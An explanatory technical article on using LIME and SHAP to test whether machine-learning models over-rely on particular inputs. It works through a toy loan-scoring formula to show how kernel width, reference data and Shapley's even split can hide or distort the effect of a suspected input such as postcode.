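# Testing whether a model over-relies on particular inputs with LIME and SHAP, and what such tests can miss

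## What does it mean for a model to rely too much on an input?

LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. For a single prediction, each method gives every input (a variable the model receives, which most papers call a feature) an attribution score, a number representing that input's share in the result. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from 2016, gets its scores by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's predictions for cases near the one being explained. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from 2017, divides the prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory. People who build or audit models often use these scores to check a suspicion, such as that a credit model relies on postcode or that a hospital model relies on some part of the record unrelated to illness. Whether the scores can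 confirm or rule out the suspicion depends first on what exactly it is, because "the model relies too much on postcode" can mean several things, and in practice one can be true of a model while another is false.

### A model known only by its answers

Both methods can treat the model as a black box: an auditor gives it as many cases as needed and records its answers without looking at its weights or code. Sometimes this is the only option. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) addresses models that are proprietary or that outsiders can reach only through a programming interface. Methods that need only a model's answers are called model-agnostic because they work on any model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives as one reason for this approach that it lets people compare very different models.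 Explanations produced after training are called post hoc, and are usually for models too complicated to interpret directly.

A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as an applicant's credit score, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that neither can replace the other, because an input that matters overall may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. LIME and SHAP scores start out local, but a suspicion of over-reliance is usually about the whole model.

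A small example shows how far the two can differ. Take a lender whose model scores each applicant by the formula

score = 0.3 + 0.3·I + 0.1·H + 0.2·I·P

where I is 1 if the applicant has a steady income, H is 1 if the payment history is clean, and P is 1 if the applicant lives in a favoured postcode. Each is 0 otherwise. The formula gives these scores:

| Steady income (I) | Clean history (H) | Other postcode (P = 0) | Favoured postcode (P = 1) | Difference |
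|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| yes | yes | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The applicant with all three advantages, written (1,1,1), scores 0.9. Changing only the postcode lowers the score to 0.7. The same change has no effect for someone without a steady income, because the formula multiplies P by I. An auditor who could see only the model's scores, and who happened to test only applicants without a steady income, would correctly find that postcode had no effect on any of them.

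### Compared with what?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that asking how much the postcode contributed to the 0.9 makes no sense until someone specifies what the input should have been instead. An auditor can't simply leave the postcode out, because the formula needs a value for P. Explanation methods therefore imitate its absence by substituting a value from other cases, which are called the reference, background or baseline data.

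Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, all work by removing inputs and observing how the model's behavior changes. They list more than a dozen ways to remove an input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common reference points as a row of zeros, the population average, or a sample of the training data. They conclude that every attribution method depends on such assumptions, and that anyone who reports scores should also report the assumptions behind them.

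The choice of reference data can hide a suspected reliance. If the lender's reference data contain only people from other postcodes, replacing P lowers the (1,1,1) applicant's score by 0.2. If half of the people in the data live in the favoured postcode, the average score after replacement is 0.8, a drop of 0.1. If the data all come from a branch inside the favoured postcode, the score doesn't change. All three results are correct for the same model, but each compares the applicant with a different group. An auditor worried about postcodes would want that group to include people who live elsewhere.

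Replacing a value can also create an off-distribution input, which is an altered case whose combination of values does not occur in real data. Suppose that in the lender's records nobody without a steady income lives in the favoured postcode. Setting I to 0 for the (1,1,1) applicant while leaving P at 1 then creates such a case. The formula still returns 0.4 for it. A trained model would also return a score, but that score would not have been fitted to any training example.

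Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, describe a model whose inputs include pregnancy status and gender. If pregnancy status is shuffled across the records, the model is tested on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, add the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born, and they count SHAP among the methods affected by this problem.

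Hooker and Mentch also ran a small simulation that shows how this happens. They generated an outcome that depended on one input, x1, plus a little noise. A second input, x2, had no influence on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 200 such points, and repeated this 100 times. Where there were data, the forest's predictions varied with x1 and hardly at all with x2. In the regions without data, where one input was high and the other low, they also varied with x2. Shuffling x2 moves many test cases into those regions, which makes x2 look important.

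Strictly speaking, the forest does respond to x2 there, but only for cases that almost never occur. Whether this is a false alarm depends on which kind of reliance the auditor cares about.

### Four senses of reliance

The weakest sense of reliance is dependence. A model depends on an input if changing that input alone changes the output in at least one case. In f(x1, x2) = x1, an example from Janzing and colleagues, the output does not depend on x2, however closely x2 tracks x1 in the data. The loan model does depend on postcode, and its different outputs for (1,1,1) and (1,1,0) are enough to prove it. Showing that a model does not depend on an input is much harder, because the auditor would have to check every combination of inputs. There are eight combinations in the loan model and over a billion in a model with thirty yes-or-no inputs.

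The size of the change also matters, and a single number is rarely enough to describe it. Postcode adds 0.2 to the scores of applicants with a steady income and nothing to the scores of the rest. If 60% of applicants have a steady income, the average effect of the switch is 0.12. If only 10% do, the average is 0.02, though each affected applicant still loses 0.2. The significance of a change also depends on how the score is used. A lender that approves loans at 0.8 would reject the (1,1,1) applicant if they lived elsewhere, while one that approves at 0.65 would accept them either way. LIME and standard SHAP scores concern this sense of reliance. Covert and colleagues class both as methods that explain how high or low a prediction is, regardless of whether it is correct.

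Correctness is the subject of the third sense, the accuracy a model loses without the input. Here the auditor needs to know the true outcomes, in this case who repaid. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a quantity they call model reliance:

model reliance = expected loss with the input scrambled ÷ expected loss with the input intact

Loss is any chosen measure of error. Scrambling replaces each person's value for the input with one from another person, chosen at random, so the input no longer carries information about the outcome. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error.

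Model reliance can disagree completely with the size of the change. Suppose a lottery had assigned people to postcodes, so that postcode had no connection with income, payment history or repayment. Scrambling postcode would then leave the expected loss unchanged, and model reliance would be 1. Yet every applicant with a steady income would still gain or lose 0.2 depending on their randomly assigned postcode. (Model reliance can also fall below 1, for instance when a model treats a bad sign as a good one.) *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) makes the same distinction for linear models, treating the size of an input's coefficient and the accuracy that depends on the input as different measures of importance.

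Accuracy-based reliance also describes only one fitted model. Fisher and colleagues stress that many models can predict almost equally well while using different inputs, so a finding about one lender's model may not apply to a rival's model that performs just as well.

The fourth sense concerns information more than any particular column of data. A model may get the information an input would have provided from a proxy, another input that carries much the same information. Adler and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which lenders explicitly excluded race from their decisions but used zip code, which is strongly linked to race in a segregated city. Because race is not an input, there is nothing to switch or scramble, and every test of its direct influence finds none. Postcode in the loan model could be such a proxy, but the formula alone can't show whether it is, because that depends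 on who lives where.

### Reliance and causes in the world

None of these is the input's effect on people's lives. Janzing and colleagues treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, which is true of any computer program, and use separate symbols for a person's real attributes and the values someone enters into the program. Typing 0 in place of 1 for P lowers the score by 0.2. Moving house might change the applicant's rent, commute or job, and might not change their chance of repayment.

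A model can rely on an input that does not cause the outcome it predicts. In one set of pneumonia records, a rule-learning system found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. A model trained on those records could predict well by relying heavily on asthma, even though asthma itself protected nobody. The medical review *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) similarly cautions that a high SHAP score may point to an unmeasured proxy rather than a direct cause. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) sets out to identify the conditions under which a model's response to an input does match a direct effect in the world, but an auditor cannot assume that those conditions hold.

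Sarpong and Commey go further and describe most attribution methods as associational, which seems to contradict the causal reading that Janzing and colleagues defend. Much of the conflict goes away if we distinguish changing the number that goes into the program from changing the person it describes, since only the second requires a theory about society.

### When is it too much?

Models are supposed to rely on their inputs, and a credit model that ignored income would be useless. Whether a model relies too much on an input therefore depends on a standard from outside the model, and that standard determines which sense of reliance matters.

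The standard is strictest for leaked data, which is information that got into the training records by accident and will not be there when the model is in use. Any reliance on it is too much. Ribeiro and colleagues describe an example in which the patient ID was strongly correlated with the diagnosis the model was supposed to predict. The validation data had the same correlation, so using the ID would have raised the model's score on the usual accuracy check.

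Other correlations are real in the data but will not hold where the model will be used. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It got 94% of held-out messages right, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. No information had leaked into the data, so relying on these words is a fault only because we expect messages elsewhere not to share the pattern, and people can disagree about that forecast. This standard may even favor a model with lower measured accuracy. The same paper describes a practitioner who picks a less accurate recommendation model because the more accurate one puts great weight on signs of "clickbait", which may drive readers away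 in the long run.

For protected attributes, the standard comes from law or ethics. Adler and colleagues note that hiring decisions may not legally be influenced by factors like race, gender or age. This seems to rule out any influence, but it is unclear whether that includes indirect influence. Deleting the race column removes a model's direct dependence on race but does not prevent redlining, in which race affects decisions through proxies. Fisher and colleagues faced this problem with COMPAS, a proprietary model that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Because they could not examine it, they used criminal records from Broward County to fit a broad class of models that reproduce its scores, and asked how much any model that did this well could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors. "Not dominant" is a far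 weaker standard than "no influence", which a defendant might reasonably care about.

Finally, an input can be accurate, lawful and informative, yet still be risky to depend on because it might fail. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) mention dead pixels in a camera and spam filters that learn a word like "hurricane" just before spammers stop using it. They built an artificial task with twenty inputs, one with a weight of 5 and the others with weights of −2. As they set the strong input to zero in more of the test cases, an ordinary classifier's error rose steadily. A second classifier, trained to withstand the loss of whichever single input would hurt most, kept roughly the same error throughout. By this standard, a model relies too much on an input if it loses more than an acceptable amount of accuracy when that input is missing.

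The lender's 0.2 can fail one of these standards and pass another. If a rule forbids any use of postcode, the lender can check whether the model breaks it by comparing the scores for (1,1,1) and (1,1,0). If the only worry is that a data supplier sometimes gets postcodes wrong, the lender needs to know how often that happens and how many decisions the errors would reverse. In that case, 0.2 may be tolerable.

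## How does LIME score the inputs of one prediction?

LIME fits a linear formula, called a surrogate, whose coefficients are the attribution scores. The surrogate only has to approximate the model in the neighborhood of the case being explained. The person running the test sets the size of that neighborhood, usually by accepting a default, and this choice can double the score of the suspected input or reduce it to zero.

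### From one case to a list of scores

People can't always read a model's own inputs. A text classifier, for example, may work on word embeddings, which turn each word into a long list of numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore describe each case both as x, the input the model receives, and as x′, a row of ones and zeros that they call the interpretable representation. For a text, each entry of x′ records whether a particular word is present.

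LIME makes N altered rows by switching some of the ones in x′ to zeros. The original algorithm picks at random how many ones to keep, then picks which ones. LIME converts each altered row z′ back into the model's input format, z, and records the model's output f(z), which for a classifier is usually the probability of one class. With N = 5,000, explaining a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by Inception, a neural network that classifies images, took about ten minutes.

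Cases close to the original should count for more than distant ones, so each altered case gets a weight:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. An unaltered copy has a distance of 0 and a weight of 1. If σ is small, the weight falls to almost nothing after a change or two, while if σ is very large, all the cases count about equally. The explanation, ξ(x), is the formula g that solves

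ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

G is the set of allowed formulas, which here are linear. L is the weighted sum of the squared differences between the model's outputs and the formula's. Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any formula with more than K nonzero coefficients, which rules those formulas out.

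Finding the best K inputs exactly is intractable, so LIME selects them approximately with lasso, a kind of linear regression that penalizes the absolute size of every coefficient. When the penalty is large, all the coefficients are zero. As the penalty falls, inputs enter the formula one after another until there are K of them. LIME then fits those K inputs again using weighted least squares without the penalty, and the resulting coefficients are the scores.

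A method needs fewer queries if it only has to find a few inputs among many. *The Query Channel* (2026) derives a minimum of roughly (K/C)·log₂(d/K) queries for any method that has to identify K active inputs out of d, where C is the most information a single query can yield. This minimum grows only slowly as d increases.

LIME scores at most K inputs, so an auditor who suspects that a model over-relies on postcode should set K high enough that postcode can't be left out. K is 10 by default for tables and texts, according to the LIME package's documentation.

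### The loan applicant again

The lender's model has three yes-or-no inputs and only eight possible cases, so we can use all of them instead of sampling. For the applicant (1,1,1), D² is just the number of inputs that an altered case changes. If all eight cases have equal weight, least squares gives

g = 0.25 + 0.4·I + 0.1·H + 0.1·P

The score for postcode is 0.1, although moving this applicant out of the favoured postcode would lower the model's output by 0.2. The formula gives 0.85 for the applicant, while the model gives 0.9.

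Both errors come from the model's I·P term, which makes the postcode's effect depend on income, while a linear formula allows only one postcode coefficient. Least squares gives an average effect, equal to 0.2 times the weighted share of altered cases that have a steady income. That share is one half with equal weights, and it approaches one as the kernel narrows because cases that have lost the steady income receive less and less weight.

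| Kernel width σ | Steady income | Clean history | Postcode | Formula's value for (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all cases weighted equally | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.850 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.886 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.900 |
| limit as σ approaches 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.900 |

So the postcode's score doubles when the tester changes a setting, even though the model and the applicant stay the same. Payment history's score stays at 0.1 because its effect doesn't depend on anything else.

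The wide kernel can also overstate an input's effect. For an applicant without a steady income, (0,1,1), postcode makes no difference, yet equal weights again give it a score of 0.1. A narrow kernel reduces that score to zero. One could defend 0.1 as a fair average over the eight cases, but it would then describe the model in general rather than either applicant.

The effect of the kernel width also depends on the list length, K. With K = 2 and equal weights, payment history and postcode tie for second place, so in a sampled version of the test, chance would decide whether postcode appeared. With a narrow kernel, postcode ranks well above payment history.

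### Tables, texts and images

For a text, switching an entry to zero means deleting the word. Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* gives the example of a spam filter classifying the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". The spam probability was 0.99 for every altered version that kept the word "channel!" and 0.17 for every version without it. LIME gave that word the only nonzero score.

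For an image, each entry stands for a superpixel, which is a patch of adjoining, similar pixels, and switching the entry off paints its patch grey. This limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no combination of grey patches can explain because the tone covers the whole picture.

Tables are harder because a value such as income can't simply be removed from a row. The package divides each numeric column into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. To make an altered case, it picks a bin at random for every column and draws a value from inside that bin. The entry in z′ is 1 if the bin is the same as the original's and 0 otherwise. Each score therefore applies to a condition such as "income is between 30,000 and 45,000", not to income in general.

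This version measures distance by counting the columns whose bin has changed, so an income just across a bin boundary counts as being as far away as one at the other end of the scale. The package also draws each column separately, so the altered cases do not preserve correlations between columns and are likely to include off-distribution inputs.

The default kernel width for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or 1.30 for the lender's three columns. The defaults are 25 for texts and 0.25 for images, with different distance measures. In the exponent, the package divides by 2σ² instead of the original formula's σ², which widens the kernel further. If half of the altered cases start out with a steady income, postcode gets a score of 0.115, close to the result for equal weights.

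In practice the starting share may be quite different, because the package draws replacement values for categorical columns in proportion to their frequency in the training data. If only one applicant in ten has a steady income, the postcode score for (1,1,1) drops to about 0.026, even though this applicant would still lose 0.2 by living elsewhere. An auditor who ran LIME with its default settings could easily conclude that postcode hardly mattered for this applicant.

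### When the scores track the model

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied LIME on the simplest kind of model, a linear one. They proved that, with enough altered cases, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's slope in that input. An input that the model ignores therefore gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. Both results support using LIME to look for over-reliance.

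However, the ratio of score to slope differs from input to input. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments, the model had ten inputs and used two of them, as f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂. With a kernel width of 1 and 10,000 altered cases, LIME gave scores of about 11.4 and −4.1. One score was nearly three times the size of the other, although the two slopes were equally steep. They advise against drawing strong conclusions from the size of a score.

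Changing the kernel width to 0.53 made the second input's score vanish. The first input kept its score, so the kernel wasn't too narrow to work. LIME in effect compares altered cases inside the original's bin with those outside it. At one critical width, the input's weighted average is the same in both groups, so LIME gives it a score of zero however steep the slope.

That analysis simplified the software in a few ways, for instance by measuring distance between the actual values. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyzed the default version for numeric columns. There, a linear model's score for an input is

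score = slope × (mean of the input in its own bin − average of its means in the other bins)

This formula does not include the kernel width, but a score can still be close to zero. This happens when the original's bin lies in the middle of the range, because the difference in brackets is then close to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with ten inputs spread evenly between −10 and 10 and a case near the center. The inputs had clear scores with the usual four bins, but all ten scores fell to nearly zero for the same model and case when they used five bins, one of which is the middle bin.

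The formula also implies that any two cases that share all their bins get the same explanation, even if the model treats them differently. When the model is not linear, the kernel width matters again. For a model trained on wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the kernel widened. LIME can also produce misleading artifacts for models that split the data into regions, as decision trees do.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that LIME's scores for text are meaningful when the model is linear or a simple decision tree. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) showed that, for smooth image models, a patch's score resembles the sum of its integrated gradients, which add up the model's slope along a path from a blank image to the real one.

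### Nobody knows the right width

Real models are rarely linear, so an auditor needs some way of choosing σ. Kopper's *LIME and Neighborhood* illustrates the difficulty using a random forest trained on a wavy curve. At one point on the curve, a good local line has a slope of −4.5. LIME recovered that slope with a kernel width of 0.08. With a width of 2, the average slope was 0.64, so an input that lowered the prediction appeared to raise it.

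In another of Kopper's simulations, an input had a slope of 5 up to a threshold and no effect beyond it. Widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 gave roughly the right slope on either side of the threshold. Smaller widths gave erratic results, and larger widths moved the estimate toward the average slope of 2.5, just as the postcode's score moves toward an average in the loan model.

This also happens with real data. *Regional Explanations* (2026) trained a random forest on German credit records of 1,000 people, with 20 inputs each, and computed LIME scores for the fifth of the records held out from training, using two slightly different widths. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign between the two widths. If one of those coefficients belonged to a protected attribute, the attribute would appear to have helped the applicant in one run and harmed them in the other.

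Advice on the kernel width conflicts. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory because it is far from the widths at which scores vanish or flip. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) objects that the default exceeds 1 with as few as two inputs and can't be regarded as truly local. Practice also varies, and *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used a width of 0.1 and only 200 altered cases, in a different software package.

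These positions are less opposed than they look, since a wide kernel makes the scores steadier but less local. If each of twenty yes-or-no entries is switched at random with even odds, only about one altered case in 52,000 differs from the original in exactly one entry. A sample of 5,000 usually contains none, so a narrow kernel has almost no nearby cases to use. *GLIME* (2023) proved a bound on how many samples are enough to estimate the scores reliably. The bound contains the factor exp(4/σ²), which grows about 160,000-fold when the kernel width σ falls from 1 to 0.5. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the real requirement may be much smaller, but narrower kernels clearly need more samples.

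Extremely narrow kernels fail, as *s-LIME* (2022) also warns. The package fits its formula by ridge regression, which adds a small penalty for large coefficients. The penalty is normally negligible, but if nearly all the altered cases have weights close to zero, it outweighs the data and pulls every score toward zero. In the loan model, with 5,000 altered cases spread evenly over the eight combinations and the package's version of the kernel, a width of 0.2 would give postcode a score below 0.001. The limit of 0.2 in the table holds only for least squares without the penalty.

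Kopper suggests using the smallest kernel width at which the coefficients are stable. That worked in the simulations, but on records of daily bicycle rentals many cases had no width that was clearly both local and stable. Molnar advises trying several kernels and seeing whether the explanations make sense. This is risky in an audit, because the tester already suspects an input and may stop at a width that supports the suspicion. It seems safer to report the suspected input's score across a range of widths. Sarpong and Commey describe locality as a modelling assumption about which altered cases should stand in for nearby alternatives, and readers can judge that assumption only if the report states it.

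### What the fit statistic can reveal

Along with the scores, the package returns two numbers that describe how well the formula fits. One is the formula's own value for the original case, which in the loan example would be 0.85 against the model's 0.9. The other is R², calculated on the altered cases:

R² = 1 − (weighted squared error of the formula ÷ weighted squared variation of the model's answers)

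An R² of 1 means that the formula reproduces every answer, and 0 means that it does no better than always predicting their average. A low value means that the model is too nonlinear within the chosen neighborhood for any linear formula to describe it well, so the individual scores deserve little trust.

A high R² is much weaker evidence, because R² measures how well the whole formula fits, and an auditor usually cares about one coefficient in it. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, takes the common view that a high R² is a sign that the coefficients represent the model's local behavior well. The loan model is a counterexample. With equal weights its R² is 0.95, which most people would call excellent, but the postcode's score is half of what the postcode is worth to the applicant. Even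 a formula that left postcode out completely would reach 0.89, because income accounts for most of the variation.

The auditor also cannot simply choose the kernel width with the best fit. Kopper points out that a tiny kernel fits almost perfectly because it covers only a single case.

Comparing LIME's formula with the model's prediction for the original case can reveal a different problem. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) used LIME to explain neural networks trained on 16 public datasets, including COMPAS and a credit-approval set, with ten cases from each. The paper allowed LIME five coefficients and 5,000 altered cases. In all 160 tasks, LIME's formula failed to match the model's prediction for the case being explained, and larger samples didn't fix this.

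Koriche and colleagues propose methods that force the formula to match the model's prediction for the original case. These did better than LIME on the measure they care about most, which is whether cases that the formula scores the same as the original also get the same answer from the model. Forcing the match would still leave the postcode with a low score, though. If we force the equal-weight formula to give 0.9 for the (1,1,1) applicant, the postcode's score rises only from 0.1 to 0.125. Payment history's score, which was exactly right before, also rises to 0.125.

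## How does SHAP divide a prediction among the inputs?

LIME's equal-weight formula gave the loan applicant 0.85, although the model's score was 0.9. SHAP avoids this mismatch because its scores always add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference value. It computes them with a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. The rule has an unusually strong justification as a way of sharing credit, but it doesn't always show what the model would do if the suspected input were different, which is what an auditor usually wants to know.

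### Sharing a joint gain

Suppose a shop owner and a worker earn 100 a day together and nothing apart. Whoever arrives second adds the whole 100. Shapley's rule averages over the two possible orders of arrival, so each of them gets 50. With more players, it averages over every possible order, so a player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds when joining those who came earlier.

Let v(S) be what a group S can earn on its own, with v = 0 for the empty group, and let M be the number of players. The Shapley value of player i is

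φᵢ = Σ over groups S without i of [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the weight, which is the fraction of all M! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second is the amount i adds to S. With three players, the weight is 1/3 when i joins an empty group, 1/6 when i joins either of the other two players alone, and 1/3 when i joins both.

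Shapley proved that no other rule has all of the following four properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what everyone earns together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the players take part in two games, each player's share of the combined earnings is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

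### From players to inputs

SHAP treats the inputs as players and the prediction as their joint earnings. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, which requires a way to calculate a prediction from only some of the inputs. SHAP keeps the applicant's own values for the inputs in S, fills in the others from the reference data, and runs the model, averaging the results if there are several reference cases. Lundberg and Lee's definition requires the filled-in values to be consistent with the inputs that are kept (conditional SHAP), but their Kernel SHAP method normally ignores that requirement (interventional SHAP). The two versions give the same result when the inputs are independent.

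Take as the reference a single applicant with none of the three advantages, (0,0,0), whom the model scores at 0.3. There are six orders in which to switch that applicant's values to those of (1,1,1):

| Order of switching | I adds | H adds | P adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, H, P | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| I, P, H | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| H, I, P | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| H, P, I | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| P, I, H | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
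| P, H, I | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each row adds up to 0.6, which is 0.9 − 0.3, so the averages do too.

Postcode gets a SHAP value of 0.1, although changing it alone moves this applicant's score by 0.2. The postcode bonus only applies to people with a steady income. It appears in P's column when I comes before P, and in I's column when P comes first. SHAP splits the bonus evenly between them, just as Shapley's rule splits the shop's 100. Linearity gives the same answer faster, because each term of the formula 0.3·I + 0.1·H + 0.2·I·P can be divided separately. In the last term, I and P contribute 0.2 together and nothing alone, so each gets 0.1.

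An auditor who reads the 0.1 as the effect of the postcode on this applicant is therefore wrong by a factor of two. The sign of a SHAP score can also mislead. For a small user study, Lundberg and Lee made up a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only one of fever and cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, fever adds 5 if it is counted first and subtracts 3 if it is counted second, so its SHAP score is the average, +1. Yet curing only the fever would raise that patient's sickness score from 2 to 5. The way participants divided the credit agreed with SHAP much better than with LIME, which is good evidence that SHAP matches people's sense of fair credit but has little bearing on whether SHAP predicts what happens when an input changes.

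### What the properties guarantee

Lundberg and Lee restated Shapley's properties for explanations of the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ·z′ᵢ

where z′ is, as in LIME, a row of ones and zeros for the inputs that are present and absent. Local accuracy requires φ₀ and all the scores to add up to the model's prediction. Missingness gives a score of zero to an input that was absent to begin with, which in practice covers any input that has the same value in the case and in the reference.

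Consistency is the most useful of the three in an audit. If an input adds at least as much to the prediction in a second model as in the first, whichever other inputs are present, its score can't be lower in the second. If the lender retrained the model and the postcode bonus grew from 0.2 to 0.3, the postcode's score would rise from 0.1 to 0.15. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME, with its usual weights, violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

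They also claimed that Shapley values are the only scores with these three properties, and that symmetry is redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample that always uses the same order instead of averaging over all of them. For the loan applicant, the order I, H, P gives scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which have all three properties but are not Shapley values. The theorem holds if symmetry is also required. In this example, only symmetry rules out giving the postcode its full 0.2. The even split is a convention about fairness, and nothing in the lender's formula favors it.

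The uniqueness result has a second limit, which matters more in practice. It applies only after someone has chosen v, the prediction for each set of available inputs, and there are many ways to choose v. Sundararajan and Najmi list several methods that compute Shapley values for the same prediction but get different results.

### The reference determines the question

For the loan applicant, changing the reference is enough to move the postcode's score anywhere from 0 to 0.2:

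| Reference | Its model score | I | H | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0), no advantages | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (1,1,0), same but for the postcode | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (0,0,1), same postcode, no other advantage | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| mixed population | 0.59 (average) | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

In the mixed population, 60% of people have a steady income, half have a clean history and half live in the favoured postcode, and the three are unrelated. Each score in this population's row is an average over its members. Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that an interventional SHAP score against a set of reference cases is always the mean of the scores against each case separately.

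They conclude that a SHAP score is an answer to the question "why this prediction rather than that one?", and that the person asking should choose which prediction to compare against. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) adds that its own version of the question, "why this prediction rather than the average?", may compare a case with an outcome that nobody has. In the mixed population, for example, the average is 0.59, a score that the lender's formula can't give anyone.

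Merrick and Taly tried different reference groups on a model that predicts loan defaults. The model gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. When they compared the borrower with only the accepted applicants, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. These are still small next to the 0.11 for recently opened accounts, but someone who saw only the first comparison would have concluded that income played no part in the rejection.

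*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) also advises choosing the reference data to suit the question. Using the default reference data is still a choice, and tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026).

The right reference depends on what the explanation is for. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a loan refusal against a reference that shares the applicant's unchangeable attributes, such as age, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. This is sensible for advising the applicant, but an audit for age discrimination that used the same reference would miss any reliance on age. Because the applicant's age would match the reference, it would by missingness score exactly zero, however heavily the model relied on it. For the lender's postcode, the clearest reference is applicants who have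 a steady income and live elsewhere.

### Kernel SHAP

Computing the scores from the definition takes a prediction for every subset of the inputs. Kernel SHAP gets the same scores from a regression like LIME's, but with different weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if there is no penalty for complexity and a row with s ones has the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

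C(M, s) is the number of rows with s ones. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, so the formula must match the model exactly for the reference and for the case being explained.

In the loan example, the other six rows all get a weight of 1/3, and the result is

g = 0.3 + 0.4·I + 0.1·H + 0.1·P

This formula matches the model for (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) but is off by 0.1 for four of the other six applicants. For (1,1,0), the same person in another postcode, it gives 0.8 where the model gives 0.7.

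SHAP's three scores match those from LIME with equal weights, though the constant is 0.3 in SHAP and 0.25 in LIME. The scores match because the model has no joint effects among more than two inputs. If the 0.2 bonus also required a clean history, each input's share of it would be 0.05 in LIME's equal-weight formula and 0.067 in SHAP.

The two kinds of weighting differ more when there are more inputs. LIME gives a row less weight the more it differs from the original, whereas SHAP gives the most weight to rows that replace either very few inputs or nearly all of them. With 20 inputs, a row that replaces one input and a row that replaces 19 each have a weight of 0.05, while a row that replaces ten has a weight of about 0.000001. Cases that closely resemble the reference therefore count as much as cases that closely resemble the applicant. This weighting removes the need to choose a kernel width,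 which caused so much trouble for LIME, but SHAP's explanation of a single case doesn't concentrate on that case's neighborhood.

With M inputs, the full regression has 2^M rows, or 1,048,576 when M is 20. With 100 reference cases, each row takes 100 model runs, for a total of about 105 million. Sarpong and Commey consider exact computation generally infeasible above about 20 inputs. Kernel SHAP therefore samples rows with probabilities proportional to their weights and fits the formula to the sample.

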